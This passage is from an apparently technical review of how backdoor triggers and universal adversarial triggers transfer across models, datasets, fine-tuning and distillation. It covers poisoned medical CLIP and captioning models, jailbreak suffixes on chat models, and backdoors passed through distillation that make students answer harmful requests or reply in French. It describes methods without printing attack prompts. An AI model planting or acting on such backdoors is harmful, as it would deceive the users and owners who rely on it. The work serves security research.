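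Khan and colleagues moved prompts and triggers unchanged between MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP on three chest X-ray datasets, and between PLIP and QuiltNet on three sets of tissue images. They measured the transfer loss defined earlier, averaged over every possible target class.

| Direction | Dataset | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP | COVID, RSNA18, MIMIC | Under 10 points |
| BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP | COVID, RSNA18, MIMIC | Considerably larger |
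| PLIP to QuiltNet, and back | Kather | Largest of the three tissue datasets |
| PLIP to QuiltNet, and back | PanNuke | In between |
| PLIP to QuiltNet, and back | DigestPath | Near zero |

Attacks made for BioMedCLIP succeeded at least 99.6% of the time, so attacks from MedCLIP, which lost less than 10 points, still had an ASR of about 90% or more. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, the loss was roughly the same in both directions. The near-zero loss on DigestPath is less impressive on QuiltNet because the reference attack there was weak.

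On DigestPath, the transferred prompt also had substantially lower clean accuracy than the victim's own backdoored prompt, so a hospital that tried it on clean pictures might reject it. A prompt that misclassifies many clean pictures may also assign some of them to the target class without any trigger, which would inflate the ASR. The evaluator could check for this by counting how often the transferred prompt assigns clean pictures to the target class.

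Transfer may have been weakest on Kather partly because that dataset has nine classes. With that many, a trigger that merely disturbs the image will seldom produce the target class. Tumour detection, the task on DigestPath, has only two classes, so every error on a triggered image counts as a successful attack.

Every test transferred the prompt along with the trigger, so these results don't show that the trigger transfers on its own. Testing the surrogate's trigger with the victim's own backdoored prompt would show whether the two models' triggers are interchangeable.

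### Why transfer may favour one direction

BioMedCLIP may simply be easier to attack than MedCLIP. This is an inference from other results in the same study, some of which Khan and colleagues took from the earlier *BAPLe* paper. The table gives the ASR of a plain BadNets patch, used with a prompt learned on the model under attack, and the ASR of the full attack after a defender blurs the images.

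| Dataset | Plain patch, MedCLIP | Plain patch, BioMedCLIP | Full attack after blur, MedCLIP | Full attack after blur, BioMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | 51.0% | 97.5% | 59.9% | 91.4% |
| RSNA18 | 37.3% | 94.2% | 51.8% | 73.3% |
| MIMIC | 28.4% | 100.0% | 55.6% | 82.1% |

The plain patch worked far better on BioMedCLIP than on MedCLIP, and two other older attacks also had higher success rates on BioMedCLIP across all three datasets. BioMedCLIP seems to respond strongly to patches, and an attack transferred from MedCLIP includes one. When an attack is transferred from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP, its patch probably has less effect, and its noise was fitted to a different model.

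The blurring results fit this explanation. Blurring removes fine noise but leaves most of a 24-pixel patch intact. It lowered the ASR by 40 to 48 points on MedCLIP and by 9 to 27 points on BioMedCLIP, so the attack on MedCLIP probably depends more on the noise. BioMedCLIP also had the higher ASR on all three datasets after image compression or a filter called feature squeezing, and on two of the three after pixel deflection.

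The surrogate may matter as well. If a patch alone already succeeds 97.5% of the time on BioMedCLIP, optimising the noise there can add little, and the resulting noise may be too weak for a more resistant model. The prompt could also be responsible, since MedCLIP's learned tokens may work better in BioMedCLIP than BioMedCLIP's do in MedCLIP. Repeating the transfer with only the patch, only the noise or only the prompt would help separate these explanations.

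### New triggers for models already poisoned

A victim model may have a backdoor that responds to a trigger it has never seen. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) studied this case in image-captioning models. In the poisoned training examples, a small second picture covered the top-left corner, and the caption described the small picture instead of the main one. The models learned a general rule to describe whatever appeared in that corner.

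After this poisoning, the attacker can choose a caption that wasn't in the training data and make a trigger for it. Lin and colleagues used surrogate image encoders, the parts of such models that convert pictures into features. They used these to make patches that had no recognisable content but whose features resembled those of a chosen picture. They also tried adding faint noise to a blurred corner. The table shows how often these triggers produced the intended caption on three poisoned models.

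| Trigger | LLaVA | Qwen-VL | MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 82.33% | 80.67% | 81.33% |
| Faint noise | 80.33% | 74.33% | 78.00% |

A caption counted as a hit if a language model scored its similarity to the intended caption at 0.6 or higher. Perfect scores were unlikely under this rule. When the models saw only the small picture that a trigger was meant to imitate, their captions passed 85.67% to 90% of the time, only 5 to 8 points more often than with the transferred patches. Every rate in the table matches a whole number of hits out of 300. If each comes from 300 tests, the margin of error for the difference between two patch rates is about six points, so the three models don't clearly differ.

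Lin and colleagues also ran triggers on a clean model. The target caption appeared for 2% of pictures with a patch and 1.67% with noise of the same strength, so poisoning probably accounts for nearly all of the success. The study gives this baseline for only one clean model, not for each of the three victim models. The clean model's rate was 43.33% with the original small picture in the corner, because a model describing an image will often mention a smaller picture visible in it.

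Whether a new trigger could work depended on the victim's training, because shared image features can't activate a rule that the victim hasn't learned. Lin and colleagues compared their attack with two others that teach a model fixed pairs of triggers and captions. Those attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time on pairs used in training, but never on a held-out pair.

It is less certain how much the surrogates differed from the victims. Lin and colleagues optimised the transferred triggers on several models together but don't name the encoders. LLaVA's image encoder stays frozen during fine-tuning, so a public copy would match the victim's exactly. If the ensemble included that encoder, the LLaVA result would be a matched test of the image features, not a transfer test. The patches in the main experiments scored 84% to 88% on the same three models with one set of pictures. The transfer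 loss therefore seems small, but the conditions may have differed in other ways.

### Perturbations that need no poisoning

Some fixed patterns work on models that nobody has poisoned. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined such a pattern as a small change *v* that alters a classifier's prediction for most natural pictures:

$$\Pr_x\,[f(x+v) \neq f(x)] \ge 1-\delta, \qquad \|v\|_p \le \xi$$

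Here *f* is the classifier, *δ* is the share of pictures on which the perturbation *v* may fail, and *ξ* limits the size of *v*. The perturbation is universal because the attacker adds the same *v* to every picture.

These perturbations aren't backdoors. Nobody has poisoned the victim, so its whole ASR is the clean-model baseline.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made one perturbation for each of six image classifiers and tested each perturbation on all six, using 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Each perturbation changed every pixel by at most 10 brightness levels. On the classifier used to make it, a perturbation changed the prediction for 84.3% of pictures on average. On the other five, the average was 52.3%, ranging from 39.2% to 74.0%.

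Transfer rates were highest between similar networks. The rate was about 73% in both directions between VGG-16 and VGG-19, two versions of one design with different depths, and 72% to 74% between VGG-F and CaffeNet, two small early networks. The mean for the remaining pairs was 49%.

These percentages are fooling rates, which here count any change of label, so a 50% fooling rate is a much weaker result than a 50% ASR. The networks assigned many pictures to a few dominant classes, which the attacker hadn't chosen. Fooling rates also need a baseline. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), random perturbations changed 8% to 10% of predictions, while perturbations made on a ResNet-18 changed 33% to 49% on other networks.

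*Fast Feature Fool* (2017) provides more direct evidence for shared features. It creates perturbations that strongly activate a network's internal layers, without using any training images. Perturbations made from four of the source networks still fooled other networks at rates between 31% and 50%. If the networks had no feature detectors in common, overactivating one network's detectors would be unlikely to affect the others so much.

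The victim's susceptibility can matter more than its similarity to the surrogate. In *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020), a perturbation made on GoogLeNet fooled GoogLeNet 34.63% of the time but VGG16 62.85% of the time. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) also reports cases where a perturbation made on another network fooled a network more often than the one made on that network itself. Something similar may have happened with BioMedCLIP, although the tests in these two papers involved neither prompts nor poisoned data.

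#### When a published backdoor trigger works without the backdoor

Attackers can also plant a universal perturbation as a backdoor trigger, as Han and colleagues did with diffusion models. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) propose limiting the trigger's effect on models without the backdoor. They call a trigger weak if adding it to inputs makes a clean model predict the target class only slightly more often, for example by no more than 10 percentage points.

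They applied this test to ADBA, a published attack that they reimplemented because its code wasn't public. On CIFAR-10, the trigger alone caused ten models that had never been poisoned to classify 85% to 97% of pictures as the target class. Planting the backdoor in one of them, a ResNet-34, raised its ASR only from 94.4% to 97.6%. Wang and Zhao had trained the other nine to imitate the clean ResNet-34, so their features may have been unusually similar to its own.

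On ImageNet-50, a set of 50 ImageNet classes, the same method's trigger succeeded on only about 1% of pictures when tested on clean models. Wang and Zhao attribute the difference to ImageNet-50's larger pictures.

### Text triggers that need no poisoning

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) studied a close equivalent in text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They searched for short token sequences that cause a chosen prediction when added to any input from a dataset. They call these sequences triggers, although the models contain no backdoor.

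One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The team used two models to search for the trigger and kept a third to test transfer. On pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, adding a single word lowered the accuracy of the two search models by 89 points on average and that of the third by 90 points. On pairs where the correct answer was "neither", accuracy fell by an average of 81 and 64 points for the two search models and 64 points for the third.

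Wallace and colleagues attribute this transfer to the training data. Words such as "nobody" appeared unusually often in contradictory examples, so the models learned to treat them as signs of contradiction. To test this, the team skipped the search and chose words strongly associated with the "contradiction" label in the data. Three such words each lowered one model's accuracy to below 4% on examples where the second sentence followed from the first. All three models had trained on the same dataset, so these results give little evidence of how well the triggers would transfer to a victim trained on different text.

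Transfer was weaker when a model had to pick a particular wrong answer from a passage. Across four types of question, triggers made on one model had a mean ASR of 43% on that model and 18% on three others, with individual transfer rates from 4% to 50%. Making triggers on two versions of the source model with different random seeds raised the transfer mean to 23%. The 72% rate in the abstract, for questions that begin with "why", comes from a trigger that the team shortened by repeatedly querying the model under attack, which is the error of tuning on the victim described earlier. The rate before shortening was 49.7%.

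The team also made a trigger that caused the smallest GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, to write racist text. The trigger produced explicitly racist output in 63% of samples from that model and 58% of samples from a version about three times as large. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which builds on this method, names the nonsensical wording of longer triggers as a major drawback.

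#### A negative result with chat models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues adapted the search to chat models, to find text that makes a model answer harmful requests. Their results led to a belief that such triggers work on almost any model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that belief on 13 open models. They measured

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max(0,\ \text{ASR with trigger} - \text{ASR without trigger})$$

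with a separate model judging whether each answer was harmful. Subtracting the rate without the trigger prevents an already compliant model from making the trigger look effective. But replacing negative differences with zero can raise the average slightly, since chance increases count and chance decreases don't.

The team made three triggers with each of three groups of source models from the earlier work. Some of these triggers transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the mean ΔASR was zero on three other models, including Llama2-7B-Chat. Transfer depended mainly on the type of safety training. Triggers transferred especially poorly to models trained on judgements of which answers are better, and more easily to models trained only to imitate example answers. Triggers also failed to transfer in either direction between the 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models, even though these belong to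 the same family.

Attacks made directly for these resistant models were often weak too. Triggers made for the larger Llama 2 model raised its ASR by only 4 points on average, so even an attack from another model that failed completely would have a transfer loss of about 4 points.

Meade and colleagues optimised each trigger on 25 harmful requests and ran the first transfer tests on the same requests, which should have favoured the attack. With so few requests, though, even 0 successes out of 25 has a Wilson interval that reaches 13%. The team also used only one search method and doesn't rule out transferable triggers for the resistant models. The team reproduced the earlier finding that triggers transfer to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4. OpenAI may have patched either model against known triggers, so those two results are harder to interpret than the ones on open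 models.

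## Transfer to another dataset, by retraining, fine-tuning or distillation

Most of the transfers described so far changed the model but kept the dataset. People who reuse someone else's code, model or model outputs usually have their own data, so an attack often has to work on a new dataset too. The new dataset can differ in its inputs, labels or task. The evaluator can calculate the ASR in the usual way if only the inputs differ, but the old target class may no longer exist if the labels differ.

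CINIC-10 is an example of the simpler case because it has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. It combines CIFAR-10 images with downsized ImageNet images, so a patch that makes a model predict "bird" on one dataset can still do so on the other. But if the victim model's owner wants to classify photographs of food, the model has no "bird" output, and the evaluator has to decide what counts as a success.

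### Finding a target in the new label list

Under the strictest rule, the target class keeps its meaning across datasets, and the ASR is measured only on datasets that include that class. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows this rule for backdoors in pre-trained image models. For example, a trigger whose target class is "dog" has an ASR on a dataset that includes dogs, but its ASR is undefined on a dataset of traffic signs.

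An evaluator could instead keep the target's index, so that class 0 remains the target whatever it represents in the new dataset. A high attack success rate under this rule shows that the attacker can force a fixed output, though perhaps not one any attacker would want.

A looser rule treats whichever class the trigger produces most often as the target. Some attacks on pre-trained models require this rule because the attacker ties the trigger to an arbitrary output and can't know which class that output will fall into. But the evaluator then picks the target after seeing the results, which can inflate the success rate. Suppose a trigger blurs the pictures, and a clean model with 100 food classes classifies 30% of the blurred pictures as soup. The trigger would have a success rate of about 30% without any backdoor. Choosing the target on half the test pictures and measuring on the other half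 prevents chance in that choice from inflating the rate. Testing a clean model under the same rule shows the success rate that blurring produces by itself.

When Gu and colleagues transferred their traffic-sign backdoor to Swedish signs, they measured the drop in accuracy. This measure doesn't require a target class, but it counts any wrong answer. Text-generating models largely avoid the problem of a target that doesn't exist in the new dataset, because they can always produce a fixed sentence or an answer in French. The evaluator can therefore look for the same output on every dataset.

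### Code models trained on other people's code

*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* tests poisoned examples that end up in a victim's dataset, which differs from the attacker's. The models read a Python function and either suggest a name for it or summarise it in a sentence. The study's attack, STAB, renames variables in some functions and pairs those functions with a fixed answer, such as the name "load_data". The new variable names differ between functions, so the trigger isn't universal.

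The study uses three collections of Python code: Py150, CodeSearchNet and PyT, which contains library packages. It tests all nine pairings of attacker's dataset and victim's dataset. The victim models are PLBART and CodeT5, two pre-trained code models fine-tuned on data that is 5% poisoned. For comparison, the study runs AFRAIDOOR, a 2024 attack that also renames variables but assumes that the attacker and victim have the same kind of data.

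The table averages the published rates over both tasks and both victim models, without any defence.

| Victim's dataset | AFRAIDOOR, same dataset | AFRAIDOOR, other datasets | STAB, same dataset | STAB, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Py150 | 78.7% | 66.2% | 79.2% | 78.0% |
| CodeSearchNet | 95.4% | 90.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| PyT | 81.3% | 76.0% | 82.4% | 81.4% |

The two attacks are almost equally strong when the datasets match. When they differ, AFRAIDOOR loses 7.7 points on average and STAB loses about one. The mean ASR across datasets is therefore 77.5% for AFRAIDOOR and 85.0% for STAB, a difference of 7.5 points. The abstract reports a 12.4% advantage for STAB, which doesn't follow from these results, although the gap on Py150 alone is close to it, at 11.8 points.

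The victim's dataset made more difference than the attacker's. Even with matched data, both attacks did about 17 points worse on Py150 than on CodeSearchNet. Py150 was the smallest training set, with 50,000 examples, so a 5% poisoning rate meant about 2,500 poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks also did much worse on PyT, which had about 10,000, than on CodeSearchNet, which had 7,500.

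"Matched" refers only to the data. The surrogate was a small network with two layers in each half, so the architecture differed in every pairing.

#### The flat-minimum explanation

The study attributes STAB's better transfer to the way it trains the surrogate. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing training method that STAB borrows, looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small shift:

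$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho}\ L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Here *θ* is the surrogate's weights, *ε* is the shift and *ρ* is the largest shift allowed. The solution is called a flat minimum because the loss changes little around it. According to the study, a surrogate at a flat minimum relies on patterns that occur in code generally, whereas one at a sharp minimum relies more on quirks of its own dataset. A trigger found on the flat surrogate should therefore transfer better to other datasets.

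Removing sharpness-aware training lowered STAB's average ASR on PLBART from 85.1% to 81.6%, compared with 79.8% for AFRAIDOOR. Flat minima would account for about two-thirds of STAB's lead over AFRAIDOOR on that model. But each average includes pairings in which the datasets match. If sharpness-aware training helps just as much in those pairings, it strengthens the attack in general rather than improving transfer specifically. Reporting matched and unmatched pairings separately would show whether it does.

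The study says that fixed triggers, such as an inserted line of code that never runs, transfer well, but it leaves them out of the transfer comparison. Including them in a test without defences would show whether optimisation improves transfer, since the victim model can learn a fixed trigger from its own training data. The results also lack a clean-model baseline, which matters because STAB chooses variable names that push the surrogate towards "load_data", and the same names might sometimes push an unpoisoned model towards it too.

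#### With a defence

The study then applied KillBadCode, a defence that looks for words whose removal makes code read more naturally. It caught nearly every example poisoned with a fixed trigger, and the ASR of those attacks fell to zero for every pairing. It caught only 18% to 24% of STAB's poisoned examples and 23% to 29% of AFRAIDOOR's.

On PLBART, the defence lowered STAB's average ASR from 85.1% to 78.3%. The drop was probably small because most of the poison stayed in the training data. The abstract reports a lower average of 73.2% after defence. A comparison of two attacks should use either undefended or defended rates for both, because mixing them can't show which attack transfers better.

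### A module that brings the backdoor with it

An attacker can avoid relying on the victim's training by supplying a component that is already trained. In *Exposing Functional Fusion*, the component is a small module called VIPER that generates extra tokens for a frozen vision transformer. The attacker trains the module and the trigger together on ImageNet100, and the study then tests both on five other datasets without retraining.

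| New dataset | Accuracy without the module | Accuracy with the module | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 94.10% | 93.56% | 99.89% |
| OxfordPets | 96.87% | 96.92% | 100.00% |
| Food101 | 90.97% | 88.68% | 99.93% |
| DTD (textures) | 59.78% | 57.97% | 100.00% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 73.93% | 70.04% | 100.00% |
| Mean | 83.13% | 81.43% | 99.96% |

The high ASR is not very surprising, because the transformer, the module and the trigger all stay the same, and only the pictures and the class names change. If the module has learned to recognise the trigger's noise, it will probably also recognise it in the new pictures. The result doesn't show whether the trigger would work without the module, which is a different kind of transfer.

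The meaning of the ASR also depends on how the study defined the target class in each new list, which the main text doesn't explain.

Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points on average and by 3.9 points on UCF101, but on ImageNet100 itself the module raised it from 86.16% to 91.44%. Neither change isolates the effect of the backdoor, because the comparison model has no module. A clean module trained on the same pictures might have raised ImageNet100 accuracy to, say, 93%, in which case the backdoor would have lowered it by about 1.6 points. A clean module might also have lost accuracy on the other five datasets because it had specialised in ImageNet100.

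### Backdoors in pre-trained encoders

Fine-tuning a whole model damages a backdoor more than retraining only the last layers, because it changes the weights that store the backdoor. Gu and colleagues found that their backdoor partly survived when they adapted the model to Swedish traffic signs, but they retrained only the last layers. Wang, Liu and colleagues consider a user who adds a new classification layer to a downloaded model and then fine-tunes all of it.

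The downloaded part is an encoder, and the list of features it computes for a picture is called an embedding. Pictures of the same kind of thing usually have similar embeddings, so the new layer can learn to label one region of the embedding space "dog" and another "truck". If a backdoored encoder places every triggered picture in the dog region, the user's training teaches the new layer to label those pictures "dog". The attacker doesn't need to see the user's data or labels, but the label list has to include dogs.

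Wang and colleagues describe two conditions for such an attack. Let *F* be the clean encoder, *F̃* the backdoored one, *T(x)* a triggered picture and *x*ₜ a clean picture of the target class. With *d* as a measure of similarity, the conditions are

$$d\big(F(T(x)),\,F(x_t)\big) > \epsilon_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad d\big(\tilde F(T(x)),\,\tilde F(x_t)\big) > \epsilon_2$$

where *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ are thresholds. The second condition is what we would expect of a backdoor. The first concerns the clean encoder, and it requires a triggered picture to resemble the target class before anyone has planted anything.

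This may explain why the attack persists after fine-tuning. An ordinary patch never appears in the user's pictures, so fine-tuning doesn't reinforce its link to the target and can erase it. If the trigger shares features with real dogs, the dog pictures in the user's dataset help preserve the link. Wang and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning leaves the first kind of similarity unchanged because it doesn't depend on the backdoor.

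But for the same reason, some of the measured success may not come from the backdoor. The study reports an ASR of nearly 100% on most of six downstream tasks, using four pre-trained models. To find out how much the poisoning added, an evaluator would fine-tune a clean copy of each encoder on the same data and test it with the same trigger.

The masked-image study by Shen, He and colleagues, described earlier, shows that such baselines can be high. In the same study, one trigger failed completely on one downstream dataset but worked on most pictures from another, so the success rate on one downstream task is weak evidence of the rate on another.

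NeuBA, an older approach, ties each trigger to a preset output chosen without reference to any class. After fine-tuning, that output falls into the region of some class, but the attacker can't choose which. A few such outputs can cover both classes in a two-class task, but they may miss some classes when there are more. Wang and colleagues plotted a ResNet-18's embeddings of CIFAR-10 pictures and found that none of NeuBA's preset outputs fell among the embeddings of dogs. Embeddings of dog pictures from the internet did fall there, which is why a few public pictures can stand in for the user's data.

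### Distilling language models

When the teacher is a language model, the student often learns from both the teacher's written answers and the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The student's owner chooses the dataset, and the attacker controls only the teacher. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* tests whether a backdoor can pass to the student when the distillation data are clean.

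Existing backdoors mostly did not transfer through distillation. The study distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and measured how often each student complied with 300 harmful requests, as judged by a language model. The students complied 0.7% to 5.7% of the time with the trigger and 1.3% to 4.3% without it, so the trigger had little or no effect.

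Five of those six teachers were weak tests of transfer because their ASR was only between 10% and 37%, which left little to pass on. The BadNets teacher scored 23.3%, whereas Li and colleagues had reported an ASR of 87.88% for a BadNets jailbreak in the benchmark that supplied five of the models. The gap may be due to different requests or a different scoring rule. The sixth teacher is more informative because its ASR was 93.3%, and its student's ASR was 2.0%.

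The study attributes this result to the rarity of the triggers. Attackers usually choose unusual words so that nobody activates the backdoor by accident, but such words appear in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. The student is therefore trained on almost no examples of the teacher's responses to them.

To test this explanation, the study built triggers from three common words that often appear separately in the distillation data but seldom together. Each word alone shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the planted behaviour, and the student copies these shifts even though the teacher's written answers look normal. The study then removed the instructions containing any of these words and gradually put them back. The backdoor transferred more strongly as more instructions were restored. This is good evidence for the explanation because the teacher and the trigger stayed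 the same.

#### Results across model families

The study used these triggers to plant a harmful behaviour (answering harmful requests) and a harmless one (replying in French). In the table, the attacker designed the trigger for Alpaca and the user distilled on Alpaca, so only the models vary.

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers, no trigger | Harmful answers, trigger | French, no trigger | French, trigger |
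|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 3B | 1.9% | 23.9% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 5.1% | 25.3% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 45.3% | 63.3% | 1.7% | 49.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 21.1% | 20.7% | 3.3% | 68.6% |

The French backdoor transferred clearly in every pair. Chat models seldom reply in French to an English request, so the low rates without the trigger leave little doubt about the cause. (The two Llama rows have identical French results, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

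The results for harmful answers are less consistent. The Qwen student had the highest ASR, but it already complied with 45.3% of the requests without the trigger. The Mistral student complied about equally often with and without the trigger, so its ASR of 20.7% is not evidence of a working backdoor. According to the study, these two students lost their safety training. Distilling the same students from clean teachers would show whether the poison caused this loss or any distillation on Alpaca would have.

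The study calls the untriggered rate the "false trigger rate". Yang and colleagues used a different measure, for which they inserted fragments of the trigger. Their test would be more demanding here, because each of the trigger's three words is common and users will often type one or two of them.

The backdoored teachers also lost some ordinary ability. The original Llama 3.1 model scored 55% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the versions with the harmful backdoor scored 45% to 47%. Their scores on two other benchmarks were within about three points of the original's.

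#### When the attacker has to guess the dataset

An attacker who publishes a teacher doesn't know which dataset the user will choose, so the study designed triggers for several datasets at once and distilled separately on each. ShareGPT contains real conversations with chatbots, and CodeAlpaca contains programming instructions. The table gives the share of harmful answers for the Llama 3 pair with the trigger and, in parentheses, without it.

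| Datasets the trigger was designed for | Distilled on Alpaca | Distilled on ShareGPT | Distilled on CodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 23.9% (1.9%) | 7.8% (2.2%) | 8.9% (2.3%) |
| Alpaca and ShareGPT | 13.8% (2.2%) | 37.7% (4.2%) | 11.8% (3.2%) |
| Alpaca, ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca | 16.9% (2.6%) | 59.9% (6.4%) | 36.9% (9.0%) |
| Clean teacher, no trigger | 10.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Adding a dataset to the design usually raised the ASR on that dataset, from 7.8% to 37.7% on ShareGPT and from 11.8% to 36.9% on CodeAlpaca. But the rate on Alpaca fell from 23.9% to 13.8% when ShareGPT was added, and recovered only slightly afterwards. Adding a fourth dataset, of mathematics problems, lowered the rates on all three, to 14.4% on Alpaca, 47.2% on ShareGPT (where the rate had risen further when CodeAlpaca was added) and 20.2% on CodeAlpaca.

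The French backdoor shows the trade-off more clearly. Its ASR on Alpaca fell from 62.8% with one dataset in the design to 55.7% with two, 31.1% with three and 12.9% with four. This may be because the teacher has to learn more combinations of words and learns each less well.

Adding CodeAlpaca raised the ASR on ShareGPT from 37.7% to 59.9%, perhaps because one candidate trigger word is common in both. Shared vocabulary would also explain why a trigger works on a dataset it wasn't designed for. One of the three words chosen for Alpaca appears 3,792 times there, but only 594 times in ShareGPT and 161 in CodeAlpaca.

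The study concludes that triggers designed for Alpaca alone generally transfer to the other datasets. On ShareGPT, the trigger did transfer to some extent, raising the backdoored student's rate of harmful answers from 2.2% to 7.8%. But even with the trigger, this student gave harmful answers no more often than a student of a clean teacher, whose rate was 9.0% without a trigger. The backdoored student starts lower because the attacker also trained its teacher to refuse when the trigger is absent. The French results support the conclusion better on CodeAlpaca, where a trigger designed for Alpaca scored 50.2%, than on ShareGPT, where it scored 13.4%.

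The user's training settings also matter. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, the harmful-answer ASR on Alpaca ranged from 23.9% to 78.9% when only the student's learning rate (the size of each training step) changed, although the paper describes the attack as robust to training settings. The student with the 78.9% ASR scored 38% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 60% at the default learning rate, so few users would keep it. At the lowest learning rate, the ASR was 39.9%, but the student gave harmful answers 31.6% of the time without the trigger, so the trigger added only about eight percentage points.

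### Distilling image classifiers

For image classifiers, the usual form of distillation combines the true labels with the teacher's probabilities. The student minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{label}} \;+\; \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_T^{\tau}\,\|\,p_S^{\tau}\right)$$

where the first term is its ordinary loss on the labels, and KL measures how far its probabilities *p*ₛ are from the teacher's *p*ₜ. The weight *α* sets how much the student relies on the teacher. The temperature *τ* flattens both sets of probabilities, so that the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher considers likely.

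Wang and Zhao used this method and two others, one that matches the models' internal features and one that matches the relations between examples. Their teacher was a ResNet-34 with a backdoor whose trigger has almost no effect on clean models. They split each dataset into two non-overlapping halves, one for the attacker and one for the user.

| Dataset | What the student matches | MobileNet-V2 | ShuffleNet-V2 | DenseNet |
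|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outputs | 97.5% | 93.1% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Features | 99.0% | 89.1% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Relations | 97.9% | 60.8% | 97.8% |
| ImageNet-50 | Outputs | 81.4% | 69.7% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-50 | Features | 97.1% | 98.5% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet-50 | Relations | 95.8% | 78.9% | 94.6% |

Wang and Zhao also ran unusually complete controls for a transfer test. They distilled clean students in each of these settings and tested the trigger on them. The clean students predicted the target class at most 4.6% of the time, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. The backdoored students were 0.5 to 2.5 points less accurate on clean inputs than the clean students.

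A plain white patch served as an unoptimised control on CIFAR-10. It scored between 75.3% and 91.4% on MobileNet-V2 with the three methods, 6 to 22 points below the optimised trigger. Most of the transfer therefore didn't depend on optimising the trigger.

The teacher's ASR was a poor predictor of the student's. Wang and Zhao varied one setting in the teacher's fine-tuning and obtained three teachers with ASRs between 99.9% and 100%. MobileNet-V2 students trained to match these teachers' outputs had ASRs of 3.6%, 33.5% and 97.4%. The suggested explanation, similar to the one for language models, is that a backdoor passes to the student only if it slightly changes the teacher's outputs on clean pictures, because the student is trained only on those.

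#### A different dataset with the same classes

The tests above used two halves of one dataset, so the pictures were new but came from the same source. Wang and Zhao also distilled a CIFAR-10 teacher on CINIC-10. The students' ASR was higher than on CIFAR-10, reaching 99.6% with the relation method, up from 98.5%.

The teacher classified only 64.58% of clean CINIC-10 test pictures correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would misclassify about 4% of the pictures as the target class, so ordinary error can't explain an ASR near 100%. But the low accuracy would give many users a reason to look for another teacher.

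CINIC-10 is also a weak test of transfer to new data because it has the same labels as CIFAR-10, the dataset on which the attacker trained the teacher, and includes some of its pictures. This is the overlap error described earlier. Repeating the test without those pictures would show how well the backdoor transfers to images from ImageNet alone.

#### Settings that the user controls

The user's choice of distillation settings can greatly change the ASR, even if the user doesn't know about the backdoor. With *α* at 0.1, so that the student relied mostly on the true labels, the ASR was 18.5%. It rose to 86.1% at 0.3 and 99.5% at 0.9. Clean accuracy was slightly higher at the low end of *α* (90.1%) than at the high end (88.1%). Temperature had a similar effect, with an ASR of 21.1% at *τ* = 1 and 96.0% at *τ* = 3. A published transfer rate for distillation therefore needs to include both settings.

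A student can also have a high ASR because it is damaged. In Wang and Zhao's version of ADBA, the earlier attack described above, a DenseNet student on ImageNet-50 had an ASR of 96.0% and a clean accuracy of 13.9%. The trigger raised the share of images assigned to the target class by only 8.6 points, so the student must have assigned most images to that class even without the trigger. Wang and Zhao had limited the trigger's strength to make the comparison fair, and the original attack might do less damage with a stronger trigger.

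A user who suspects the teacher can try to clean it before distilling. Wang and Zhao applied the defence neural attention distillation, which needs a small set of clean pictures, to three backdoored CIFAR-10 teachers. The ASR of students distilled from these teachers fell from at least 96.6% to between 3.2% and 9.8%, about the same as for clean students, and their clean accuracy fell by 2.6 to 5.4 points.
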